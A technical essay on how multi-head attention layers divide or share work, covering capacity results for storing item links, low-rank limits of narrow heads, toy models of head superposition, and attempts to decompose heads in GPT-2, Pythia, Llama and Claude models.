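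Adler tried up to 64 heads at various total widths, with ten training runs for each combination, and measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that the layer predicts). The minimum budget for a given m and d was the smallest D_K at which at least one head count reached an average F1 of 0.99 on new contexts.

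F1 stayed low as the budget grew and then jumped to nearly 1 within a narrow range. The minimum budgets closely followed a line:

D_K ≈ 1.19 × (m log m)/d

The logarithm is natural. For m = 512 and d = 64, the formula gives 1.19 × 512 × 6.24/64 ≈ 59. Leaving out three settings with d = 16, where the vectors have too few dimensions for the theory to apply well, lowers the coefficient to 0.966 and the prediction to 48.

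The best number of heads also grew with m/d, though less regularly:

h ≈ 1.65 × (m/d) − 6.64

This gives 6.6 heads for the same example. Adler tested only head counts that were powers of two, and the best heads at this setting had width 14, so the best layer probably had four heads and a total width of 56. The noise calculation gives an optimum of eight heads, with four doing almost as well.

The line for h falls to a single head at m/d ≈ 4.6, which suggests that splitting the budget is not worthwhile when overlap is mild. The two larger settings support this. At m/d = 4, the best widths were 21 for d = 32 and 24 for d = 64, close to the full fitted budgets of 23 and 26, so one head was probably enough. At d = 16, however, the best width was only 5 against a fitted budget of 20, which points to about four heads.

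In another series, Adler kept m/d at 8 while raising m from 128 to 4,096. The theory predicts that the budget will grow only as fast as log m in this case, and it roughly did from m = 512 onward.

Adler next let each of 128 items link to several others, with d = 32. The budget followed the number of links, m′, and a single line fitted graphs with 1 to 16 links per item:

D_K ≈ 0.46 × (m′/d) × log₂ m

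With 16 links per item, this comes to about 206. More links also required more heads. A single head leveled off well below perfect F1 with two links per item, as did two heads with four links per item.

The construction for these graphs divides the links among the heads so that no two links in the same head share a source or a target. An item with four partners therefore appears in at least four heads, each of which stores one of its links.

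### A full layer with GPT-2's token vectors

Several heads still had an advantage when Adler added softmax and then a value channel. The most realistic test used a full transformer block, including a small network that processes each position separately after attention. The items were the 6,144 most frequent tokens in WikiText-103, represented by frozen 768-dimensional vectors from GPT-2.

The block had to retrieve the answer in two steps. Suppose the stored permutation maps "red" to "seven", and one of the 16 positions in the context holds the sum of the vectors for "seven" and "river". Given the query "red", the block should output "river". It has to use the permutation stored in its weights to get from "red" to "seven", then find the position that contains "seven" and output the other token there. The block needs only that one position from the context, so this task too never requires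 a layer to attend to two positions at once.

Adler trained the block with 1, 2, 4 or 8 heads at total key widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, with seven runs per combination. Several heads gave higher accuracy than one at every total width. With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly with total width and approached its maximum at around 512. The best layers usually had four or eight heads.

A single head improved between widths 64 and 128. At widths of 256 and above, many single-head runs had an accuracy of about 0 because they always predicted a null token that was never the answer. The other runs reached about 0.81 and barely improved with more width.

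The collapse must be a failure of training, because a head of width 256 can do whatever a head of width 128 can by setting the additional weights to zero. Splitting the budget therefore helped partly by making a good solution easier to find, which the noise calculation doesn't cover. The simple formula for D_K gives only 83 for 6,144 items in 768 dimensions, far below the width at which accuracy leveled off. Its constant applies to the stripped-down model with random vectors, so the formula isn't a guide to sizing a real layer.

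### What a single head can do with a better design

Adler notes that the figure of (m/d)² log m applies to one way of building a single head and is not a lower limit for all of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a cheaper design. They don't assign signatures to the items. For each link, they form the matrix that maps the source's vector to the target's vector, add up these matrices, and squeeze the sum through r random directions. They prove that such a matrix can store N links when

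r × d ≥ N × (a power of log N)

A head of width r has this kind of QK circuit, so r would need to be about m/d, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of (m/d)².

The random signatures account for the difference. When one head stores m of them, accidental matches between all pairs of signatures produce noise of about (m/d)/√r relative to the signal. In the design of Nichani and colleagues, only the overlaps between item vectors and the random directions cause noise, which is about √(m/(r × d)) relative to the signal. However, their theorem assumes separate random vectors for sources and targets, whereas Adler's items use one vector for both roles. The theorem also counts a link as stored when the right target gets the highest score, without requiring a common threshold.

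Even with this design, one head can hold only so much. Its QK circuit is a single d × d matrix, and making the head wider than d adds nothing that the matrix can use. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove where the limit lies for n random pairs of vectors. For large n, a matrix that gives every item's partner the highest score among all n candidates exists if

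d² > 2n log n

and below that threshold no matrix can do it, whatever method produced it. A rough calculation explains the formula. If the right partner scores 1, a wrong candidate typically scores about √n/d, and the highest of n wrong candidates scores about √(2 log n) times as much. The right partner wins when the product of the two is less than 1.

The theorem describes very large n. For smaller problems, Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that lowers the threshold by 3n log log n. The correction makes a considerable difference at the sizes Adler used:

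| Items m | Dimensions d | d² | 2m log m | After the correction | Single head in Adler's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,242 | 636 | Probably enough |
| 256 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,839 | 1,524 | Below 0.99 F1 at every width tried |
| 512 | 64 | 4,096 | 6,388 | 3,576 | Below 0.99 F1 at every width tried |

For 256 items in 32 dimensions, d² is below the threshold with or without the correction, so the single head's failure is expected under the theorem. For 512 items in 64 dimensions, the corrected threshold is slightly below d², so a suitable matrix may exist that training did not find.

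The comparison is approximate because the two criteria differ. In Adler's test, a wrong candidate that outscores the right partner does harm only if it is in the same 16-item context, which has about a 3% chance of happening with 512 items. But Adler's layer has to use the same threshold for every item.

The case for several heads is therefore strongest when there are too many links to fit into one matrix. The block construction still works then, given enough heads and a d at least proportional to log m. With far fewer links, theory alone doesn't show that one good head would need a much larger budget than several would.

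The GPT-2 experiment falls into this easier range. For 6,144 items, 2m log m is about 107,000, while d² is about 590,000. If GPT-2's token vectors were random, one head could store the whole permutation. Real token vectors overlap more than random ones, and Adler expects this to increase interference. The single head's limit of 0.81 could come from that overlap, from training difficulties, or from both, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

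### Heads can be too narrow

When the total width is fixed, adding heads makes each one narrower. In the GPT-2 experiment, eight heads were too many for a total width of 64, which left each head a width of 8.

A wider head allows more distinct patterns and clearer margins between the highest score and the runner-up. In a head of width 1, each query and each key is a single number, and the score is their product. Every positive query therefore gives its highest score to the largest key, and every negative query gives its highest score to the smallest. Only two tokens can ever come first, however many the context holds. With width 2, 16 keys spaced evenly around a circle can each come first for some query, but the runner-up still scores 92% as much as the winner.

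*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) studied this limit for whole attention patterns. For a text of ℓ tokens, a head's scores form an ℓ × ℓ table whose rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d_k. When d_k is smaller than ℓ, the head can't produce some attention patterns. Models usually divide a fixed width among their heads, so each head becomes less flexible as the number of heads grows. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that adding heads eventually hurt performance when the total width was fixed, but continued to help when each head kept its width. They proposed making each head as wide as the input is long, regardless of the number of heads.

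For some tasks, no reasonable number of narrow heads can replace a wide one. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, construct a function that a single full-width head can compute for a context of any length. One layer of narrow heads can't even approximate it unless the number of heads grows exponentially with d. A later version, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, bases the function on finding the nearest neighbor of a vector.

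Adler's task is easier to divide among heads because its items are fixed in advance. A head can learn a short signature for each of 512 known items, and log m dimensions can distinguish many items. To find the nearest neighbor of an arbitrary vector, a head has to compare all d coordinates, but a narrow head has access to only a few combinations of them. Splitting a layer into many small heads therefore works well for storing a long list of known links but poorly for comparisons that need the whole vector.

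### Whether trained heads adopt the blocks

Adler did not show that the trained heads divide the items into disjoint blocks. The experiments, including those in the appendices, measure F1, accuracy, minimum budgets and the best number of heads, but not which head recognizes which link.

Several heads could also outperform one without dividing the items. In a layer with softmax, each head might store all the links imperfectly but make different mistakes, so their summed output is more reliable than any single head's. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this shared storage from a division into blocks. Averaging is less useful under the max-over-heads rule, because one head's false match is enough for the layer to report a link. Even then, links could still belong to overlapping groups of heads.

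Removing heads from Adler's trained layers would help distinguish these possibilities. If each of eight heads stored a separate block of links, all equal in size, removing one head would destroy about an eighth of the links and leave the rest intact. If the heads shared the links, removing one would slightly weaken many links.

The closest evidence on trained heads comes from a different task, memorizing arbitrary labels. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis, 2023) examines how many such labels an attention layer can memorize. Its proof assigns each head its own set of examples. On all other examples the head is saturated, meaning it puts nearly all its attention weight on one token.

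They then trained layers to memorize a random label, one of 100, for each example. Four heads could memorize about 550 examples and eight heads about 1,300, so capacity grew slightly faster than the number of heads. They counted a head as saturated on an example if it gave one token more than 0.99 of its attention weight. Many heads were saturated on most examples, but almost every example had at least one unsaturated head. This fits the assignment in the proof, but it doesn't establish that each example depends on a single head. An example with two or three unsaturated heads might depend on all of them, and a saturated head can still contribute to the answer through the token it copies.

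## Small tasks in which heads share the work

Adler's experiments do not show whether the trained heads divided the links or shared them. This is easier to determine in very small models, where researchers choose the task, know at least one correct way to solve it, and can read every weight. In several such models, the heads shared the work. But sharing alone is weak evidence that a layer has too few heads, because some of these models could have solved their task more simply.

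### More skip-trigrams than heads

A skip-trigram is a rule of the form [A] … [B] → [C], which predicts C when the current token is B and A occurred anywhere earlier. Two examples are "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head confuses them because both begin with "keep". Anthropic calls rules that conflict in this way *OV-incoherent*.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes one-layer models trained on random sequences in which a few rules, such as [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5], held more often than chance. All the rules began with the same token. When a model had fewer heads than rules, it spread each rule over at least two heads. Anthropic saw this as the attention version of storing five features in two dimensions, and called it attention head superposition.

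An invented example shows how two heads could hold three rules this way. Suppose that, after a [0], the tokens 1, 2 and 3 should lead to X, Y and Z. Head A attends to [0] from tokens 1 and 3, and head B attends to it from tokens 2 and 3. Each adds a fixed set of logits whenever it does so:

| Current token | Head A adds to X, Y, Z | Head B adds to X, Y, Z | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
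| 1 | 3, −3, 2 | nothing | 3, −3, 2 | X |
| 2 | nothing | −3, 3, 2 | −3, 3, 2 | Y |
| 3 | 3, −3, 2 | −3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 4 | Z |

On token 3, head A alone would predict X and head B alone would predict Y. When their outputs are added, they cancel on X and Y and reinforce each other on Z.

### Two heads are enough

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected this account. Two heads can implement a large number of these rules with zero loss, without relying on a delicate pattern of interference. Here e(B) denotes the logits that favor the right completion of token B.

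- The *copying head* always attends to the current token and writes +e(B), as if [0] had occurred.
- The *negative copying head* attends to [0] if there is one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes −e(B).

If [0] occurred, the sum is e(B) + 0, which gives the right prediction. If it didn't, the sum is e(B) − e(B) = 0, and the model assigns every next token the same probability.

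Softmax makes the negative copying head's attention depend on whether [0] is present. Suppose the head gives [0] a score of 20, the current token 10 and every other token 0. In a sequence of 11 tokens, the head puts more than 99.99% of its attention on [0] when [0] is present, and about 99.95% on the current token when it isn't.

The same pair of heads can handle additional rules that begin with [0], as long as both heads are wide enough to store the table of completions. The rules are entries in one table and all depend on the same condition, so counting each as a separate function had overstated how much the layer had to do. Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions.

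Trained models, however, divided the rules between the two heads instead of settling into one copying head and one negative copying head. Anthropic didn't spell out how, but the heads could be swapping roles from token to token. For example, head A could copy and head B cancel when the current token is 1, and the reverse when it is 2. The current token determines each head's query, so a head can behave differently for each token. With ten rules, the roles can be assigned in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all with the same predictions. Only two of these give each head the same role throughout, so random starting weights would probably lead to one of the other 1,022.

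The negative copying head would also seem to have no effect in a removal experiment that tested only examples of the rules. Removing it changes nothing in sequences that contain [0], but in all others the model would predict completions where it shouldn't.

### Undoing the sharing with gates

Researchers have proposed separating shared rules with a *gated attention block*, a larger attention layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output. They tested it on a four-head model that had learned five OV-incoherent rules. Four of the rules each had a head of their own, meaning the model still gave the right completion with any or all of the other heads set to zero. The fifth rule was spread over all four heads.

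The gated block had eight heads. Each head learned an extra pair of short vectors for every position, whose dot product, limited to the range from 0 to 1, sets a gate:

gate_ij = min(1, max(0, u_i · v_j))

The block multiplies the ordinary attention weight from position i to position j by this gate. Training minimizes the error in reproducing the original output, plus a penalty for having several heads open on the same pair of positions. The penalty depends on the sum of the gate values, each raised to the power 0.6. One fully open gate adds 1 to this sum, while two half-open gates add 2 × 0.5^0.6 ≈ 1.32, so using one head gives a lower penalty.

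After training, each of the five rules had its own head. The layer is easier to read and behaves nearly the same, but this doesn't establish that five parts is the natural division. Two heads could have done the whole task, and the penalty favors one head per rule whether or not the original worked that way. The method also can't separate functions that are spread over several layers, and the tests covered only toy models.

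### Two earlier tokens at once

In the skip-trigram models, the earlier token stays the same and the current one varies. In a related toy model, called *OV-coherent*, the current token is always the same readout token at the end of the sequence, and the answer depends on two earlier signal tokens. Each signal token is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the two can appear anywhere among tokens that don't affect the answer. The model has to name the pair regardless of order, so there are ten possible answers, six with two different numbers and four with the same number twice.

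The main model had one layer and two heads of width 5, and it solved the task perfectly. Each head followed a strict priority order and attended almost entirely to whichever signal token ranked highest. In the example analyzed in detail, the order was 2, 3, 4, 1 for head A and 1, 4, 3, 2 for head B. These orders are the reverse of each other, so the two heads always cover both signal tokens.

The priorities also carry information about tokens that a head doesn't attend to. If head A attends to 3, there can't be a 2 in the sequence, because head A would have attended to the 2 instead. It can therefore raise the answers 33, 34 and 13 without raising 23. The head thus follows nested conditions: if there is a 2, it raises every pair containing 2; otherwise, if there is a 3, it raises every remaining pair containing 3; and so on.

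| Signal tokens | Head A attends to | Answers head A raises | Head B attends to | Answers head B raises | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 33, 34, 13 | 4 | 44, 34, 24 | 34 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 22, 23, 24, 12 | 1 | 11, 14, 13, 12 | 12 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 44, 14 | 4 | 44, 34, 24 | 44 |

If each of the two heads adds 1 to the answers in its set and subtracts 1 from the rest, the correct answer gets 2 because it is in both sets. Answers in only one set get 0 because the heads cancel out, and all others get −2. The trained weights were less tidy but followed the same scheme, and only the correct answer received a positive contribution from both heads.

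One head of width 4 can produce all ten answers, so the fact that two heads produce them does not establish superposition. The single head attends equally to both signal tokens, and each token adds 3 to the score of its own double and 2 to the score of every mixed pair that contains it. For tokens 3 and 4, the answer 34 gets 2 + 2 = 4, while 33 and 44 get 3 each. For two 3s, the answer 33 gets 6 and the mixed pairs containing 3 get 4. Two-head models still used reversed priorities when each head was wide enough to solve the task alone, so a shortage of heads can't explain the sharing. Two heads of width 1 could also solve the task, and the case for some kind of compression is stronger there.

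Some functions of two tokens do need more than one head. *Exclusive-or* is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites a finding that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute it. The reason is short if the head reads the bits a and b from a separate, fixed position. Softmax divides everything by the same positive total, which can't change the sign of the result. Once the classifier's threshold has been absorbed into the values, its decision is therefore the sign of a sum

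f(a) + g(b)

in which each term depends on one bit. Exclusive-or requires f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) to be positive, and f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) to be negative. But both pairs add up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which can't be positive and negative at once.

Two heads with opposite priorities can together compute the exclusive-or of two bits, though neither computes it alone. The first head attends to a 1 if there is one and writes +1 when it does, so it computes "at least one 1". The second attends to a 0 if there is one and writes −1 only if there isn't, so it subtracts "both are 1". If both bits are 1, the two outputs cancel. If both are 0, neither head writes anything, and if the bits differ, the total is 1.

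### Five attention units in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a model in which the functions are separate and outnumber the heads. The researchers created five attention units, each with its own fixed OV weights. For every example, they generated a random residual stream and a random attention pattern for each unit. The target was the summed output of all five units, with negative numbers replaced by zero. The model had to approximate this target with two heads. It could learn only a table of mixing weights, which combined the five attention patterns into two and the five sets of OV weights into two in the same proportions.

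Write m_i for the two mixing weights of unit i. Multiplying out the two heads gives, before the cutoff at zero,

output = Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) × (unit i's attention pattern applied with unit j's OV weights)

The five terms with i = j are the ones the model should produce. The other twenty are interference, in which the layer attends where one unit should but moves the information another unit should move. The model can't remove them all, for the same reason that a network can't store five features in two dimensions without interference. Anthropic found an arrangement that strongly resembles those in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

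The formula also suggests why sparsity in the OV weights matters so much. Unit j's OV weights are fixed and always present, so an unwanted term appears whenever unit i attends to something. Even if attention is rare, that term is harmless only if unit j's weights read little or nothing at the attended position, or if the cutoff removes the result. Anthropic saw superposition when the OV weights were sparse and mostly didn't when they were dense.

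This is the clearest case of heads in superposition among the toy models, but it leaves out the part of attention that is hardest to share. The model receives the five patterns ready-made and adds them with weights that can be negative. A real head has to produce its pattern from queries, keys and a softmax, and its attention weights can't be negative. The experiment shows that sharing would help if heads could form the required mixtures. There are signs that language models do something similar. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, got worse reconstructions when they tied each feature to a single head, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found query and key components with weight in every head of a layer.

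### Heads that look alike only on average

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) came across possible sharing among heads while studying something else. Their models had two attention layers, each with eight heads of width 8. Every training sequence showed two labeled handwritten characters, then a third for the model to label. The characters came from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label, and one of the two examples always belonged to the same class as the third character.

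Early in training, the models found the matching example and copied its label. Later they used a learned association between the character and its label to pick that label from the two available. The second-layer heads did this with skip-trigrams of the form [label] … [character] → [label]. Singh and colleagues confirmed that each head copies labels. They left one head active at a time and set its attention by hand, and the more attention it gave to the correct label, the more often the model chose that label.

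There were 12,800 rules for eight heads. Averaged over many sequences, the heads looked almost identical, and each gave the correct label about 80% of its attention. On single sequences, however, two heads often differed considerably. If the heads divided the classes among themselves, each would be strong on some classes and weak on others, and averaging would hide this.

To find out why the heads stopped at 80%, Singh and colleagues sharpened the heads' attention by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. Sharpening improved any head when it was the only one active in its layer, but sharpening one head with all eight active often made the model worse. The researchers suggest that the heads hold the rules in superposition and use intermediate attention weights, though they call the evidence preliminary.

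The temperature result could also arise if all heads store the same rules imperfectly and make different mistakes. On some sequence, head A might give the correct label 0.45 of its attention and the wrong one 0.55, while head B gives them 0.70 and 0.30. The correct label then gets more total attention, 1.15 to 0.85. Sharpening head A until all its attention goes to the wrong label changes the totals to 0.70 for the correct label and 1.30 for the wrong one. Averaging over errors would therefore produce the same coupling even if the heads did not divide the rules. As with Adler's layers, removing heads one at a time would help distinguish the two explanations. If the heads divide the classes, each removal should consistently hurt performance on particular classes.

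### Separate subspaces, shared heads

Heads might divide the work more cleanly if the task itself had separate parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built such tasks from five hidden processes, or factors, running side by side. At each step every factor emits a symbol, and the model receives one token that stands for the whole combination. There are 432 such tokens, and nothing in them indicates that there are five factors.

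To predict the next token, a model has to keep an estimate of the hidden state of each factor. If the five factors are independent, two numbers per factor are enough, for a total of ten dimensions. Allowing for every possible dependence between factors would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. The trained models used about ten, with an orthogonal subspace for each factor. They tended toward this arrangement early in training, even when dependencies between the factors made it slightly inaccurate.

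*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether each subspace gets its own head or group of heads in the same kind of process. It found that this need not happen, because a head may serve one factor, combine with other heads to serve one factor, or contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the *spectrum* of the process, which is the set of eigenvalues that determine how the influence of past tokens changes with distance.

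Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, had already worked out the role of the spectrum for a single factor. Their process has three hidden states and at each step moves from the current one to each of the other two with probability x. The influence of a token n steps back is proportional to ζⁿ, where ζ = 1 − 3x. At x = 0.15, ζ is 0.55 and the influence falls smoothly (0.55, 0.30, 0.17). One head can reproduce this with attention that decays at the same rate. At x = 0.45, ζ is −0.35 and the influence alternates in sign (−0.35, 0.12, −0.04). One head can't reproduce this because attention weights can't be negative, and single-head models did worse. Models with two heads learned the predicted solution, in which the heads write in opposite directions and their difference gives the alternating signs.

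Only the difference matters here, which leaves the individual patterns partly free. In this invented example, head A writes with a positive sign and head B with a negative one, and any remaining attention goes to a position from which they write nothing:

| Steps back | Head A, tidy | Head B, tidy | Head A, untidy | Head B, untidy | A − B in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
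| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

Someone looking at the untidy heads one by one would have trouble seeing the alternation. *Effective subspace attention*, the measure that *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces, recovers it by combining each head's attention with what its OV circuit does to one factor's subspace. In the simplest case, where each OV circuit only scales the factor's signal by some number g, it amounts to

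E(i, j) = Σ_h g_h × A_ij^h

A negative g means the head writes in the opposite direction. In both versions in the table, g is +1 for head A and −1 for head B, and E is the same.

The same freedom exists across factors. Suppose factor 1 requires one attention pattern and factor 2 another. Two specialized heads could supply one each. Alternatively, head A could use a blend of 75% of the first pattern and 25% of the second, and head B the reverse. Writing to factor 1's subspace with strengths of 1.5 for head A and −0.5 for head B restores the first pattern exactly:

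- share of the first pattern: 1.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 1
- share of the second pattern: 1.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0

Swapping the strengths does the same for factor 2. Both heads now serve both factors, but no interference remains in the output. If two factors have the same eigenvalue, they require the same pattern, so a single head wide enough to carry both signals can serve both without cancellation.

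### When sharing is forced and when it is optional

Comparing the number of functions with the number of heads is useful only after working out which functions are independent. Two heads can exactly implement five skip-trigrams with a common first token, but not five independent attention units. When there are too many independent functions, heads have to share or drop some of them, and sparsity makes sharing the better choice. A function of several tokens forces heads to combine if it resembles exclusive-or or requires negative weights, but not if one average over the tokens is enough, as in the OV-coherent task.

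In the remaining cases, heads don't have to share the work, and the loss may not favor specialized solutions over shared ones. Heads can share regression tasks in this way too. When many shared solutions and only a few specialized ones work equally well, we can learn little about interference from finding a shared one.

Training sometimes divides the work cleanly among heads. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), models with four heads learned to recognize sequences that contain both of two target symbols. When all the weights were trained together, two heads came to attend to the two target symbols, and the other two developed no preference for them. When the attention and output weights were trained in separate phases, one head still became almost fully selective, but the second often gave its symbol little more attention than it gave the irrelevant ones.

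## Shared features and shared inputs in language models

Unlike with a toy model, nobody has a list of the functions that each layer of a language model has to perform. Researchers have to recover them from the trained weights and activations, and the method they choose affects how many functions they find and how many heads each one seems to need.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of narrow units

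One approach is to train a substitute for a whole attention layer out of simpler parts. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call their substitute Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It consists of thousands of units that resemble heads. Each unit has an attention pattern A, but its OV circuit reads along a single direction w_v and writes along a single direction w_o:

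z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

output at position i = z_i w_o

The number z_i measures how active the unit is at position i. At each position, the layer keeps only the K most active units and adds up their outputs. Training gives Lorsa the same residual stream as the original layer and minimizes the mean squared difference between the two outputs. He and colleagues did this for every layer of two models:

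| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

A unit that moves only one kind of information and is rarely active should be easier to understand than a head. Many of the units were specific versions of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. One unit in Pythia-160M copies only "you". If "thank you" appeared earlier and the text reaches "thank" again, the unit makes "you" more likely.

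He and colleagues could simplify what Lorsa's units move, but not how they choose where to attend. Performance fell sharply when the QK circuits were narrower than those of the original heads, so they kept the full width and reduced the number of weights by having groups of 64 or 128 units share one QK circuit. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it learned its own QK circuits, and 12.4% when they were fixed to those of the original heads. The original attention patterns therefore suit the units almost as well as newly learned ones.

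To trace the units back to the original heads, they calculated how much of each unit's output came from each head, averaged over more than a million tokens. They then counted the fewest heads that together supplied over 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. (The main text of the paper says that about 25% of units draw on several heads, but this breakdown, from its appendix, adds up to half.)

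The count depends on the 90% cutoff. A unit that gets 88% of its output from one head and 12% from another counts as needing two heads, just like a unit with an even split. The count also doesn't distinguish duplication from superposition. The "you" unit draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 (heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, counting from zero), but both are induction heads and may be doing the same job, with their outputs added together.

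### Features that draw on several heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, left the attention patterns as they were and decomposed the heads' outputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kissane and colleagues stacked the averaged value vectors of all H heads in a layer and trained an autoencoder to rebuild the stack:

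[r¹; r²; …; r^H] ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is its strength. In GPT-2 small, each dictionary held at least 24,576 features, and an average of 3 to 21 were active at a time, depending on the layer. Because the input is a stack, each d_i divides into one block per head, and the relative length of a block indicates how strongly that head writes the feature.

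In the second layer of a two-layer model, one feature predicts "board" by induction. A single head explained 94% of the variance in its activity. Another feature in the same layer is active in questions starting with "Which", and it draws on several heads. The three heads that contributed most all moved information from the word "Which", but when the word appeared twice in a text, one of them attended mostly to the more recent occurrence and another attended about equally to both. The heads might be jointly computing one feature, or each might be computing a slightly different one.

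The autoencoder can't settle this because it learns which outputs tend to occur together. If two heads had separate jobs that always came up in the same texts, an autoencoder could save a dictionary entry by using a single entry for both heads' outputs.

Jermyn and colleagues measured how much sharing helps across a whole layer. They trained a dictionary of 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. Each feature moves one kind of information, using its own mixture of the attention patterns A^h of the layer's heads:

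pattern of feature i = Σ_h ℓ_ih A^h

They compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head's pattern. At the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of its features linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that functions are spread across several heads, but called all of these results preliminary. A free mixture can always fit at least as well as a single pattern, so it should have some advantage even if most functions belonged mainly to one head. But a factor of two to four is hard to attribute to small corrections from the other heads.

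They also found signs of sharing between layers. One autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. A method that decomposes one layer at a time would miss this sharing or count the same function twice.

Even so, Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of a function spread over several heads in a real language model. They were looking for a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit and the "Which" feature probably don't qualify, since each contributing head makes some sense by itself. There is good evidence that several heads often contribute to the same feature, but much weaker evidence for the stronger kind of sharing found in toy models, where the heads produce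 the answer only because their errors cancel.

### Several jobs in one head

Researchers have clearer examples of single heads with several jobs. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features that each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small writes most strongly. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two jobs.

Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoder, that of head 10.2, whose features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

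Jobs that share a head without competing for its attention pattern can also avoid interfering in their outputs. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes along only one direction, so its output alone doesn't show a later component which of the neuron's meanings is active. A head of width 64 can write along 64 perpendicular directions and use different directions for different jobs.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such directions in the weights of GPT-2 small. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

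M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In an OV circuit, each piece reads along one direction and writes along another with strength σ. In a QK circuit, each piece matches one direction in the query position with one in the key position. All the u directions are perpendicular to one another, as are all the v directions. The researchers gave every piece a multiplier between 0 and 1 and trained the multipliers to minimize

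difference from the original model's predictions + λ × sum of the multipliers

so that pieces the task did not need would shrink toward zero. On the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, the model needed only about 9% of the pieces to reach an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model.

They then examined head 9.6, one of the name movers that copy "Mary" to the output. One direction separates names from actions, averaging +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words like "went" and "gave". A second direction responds to names in general, often more strongly at their first mention. A third responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later tokens.

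Ahmad, Joshi and Modi propose that these are three separate jobs, but the three could also be parts of one job. A head that copies names has to distinguish them from other words, and it may need somewhere to attend when there is no name to copy. Singular value decomposition also produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, whether or not the model's functions are perpendicular. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating the directions as real subroutines.

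The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links years, pieces of long words and line breaks is a more convincing example. Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens on which it had the largest effect. They plotted each set along its directions of greatest variation, and the three behaviors formed separate clusters in all three plots. They did not determine whether any of these behaviors extends to other heads.

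### One function or hundreds?

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how easily one can count a single job as several. Earlier work had found that this head picks the answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no such questions among the texts where it was most active, but they found it active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied something from it.

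The head's key weights map the features involved close together, so the head treats "correct answer" and other kinds of relevant content almost alike. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud without clusters. The features themselves differ from case to case and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, which on its own would suggest several jobs. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, very general job, though they examined only a handful of examples in detail. A researcher who sorted the head's features by topic might well have concluded that it had several, so the figure of 90% for GPT-2 small could be too high.

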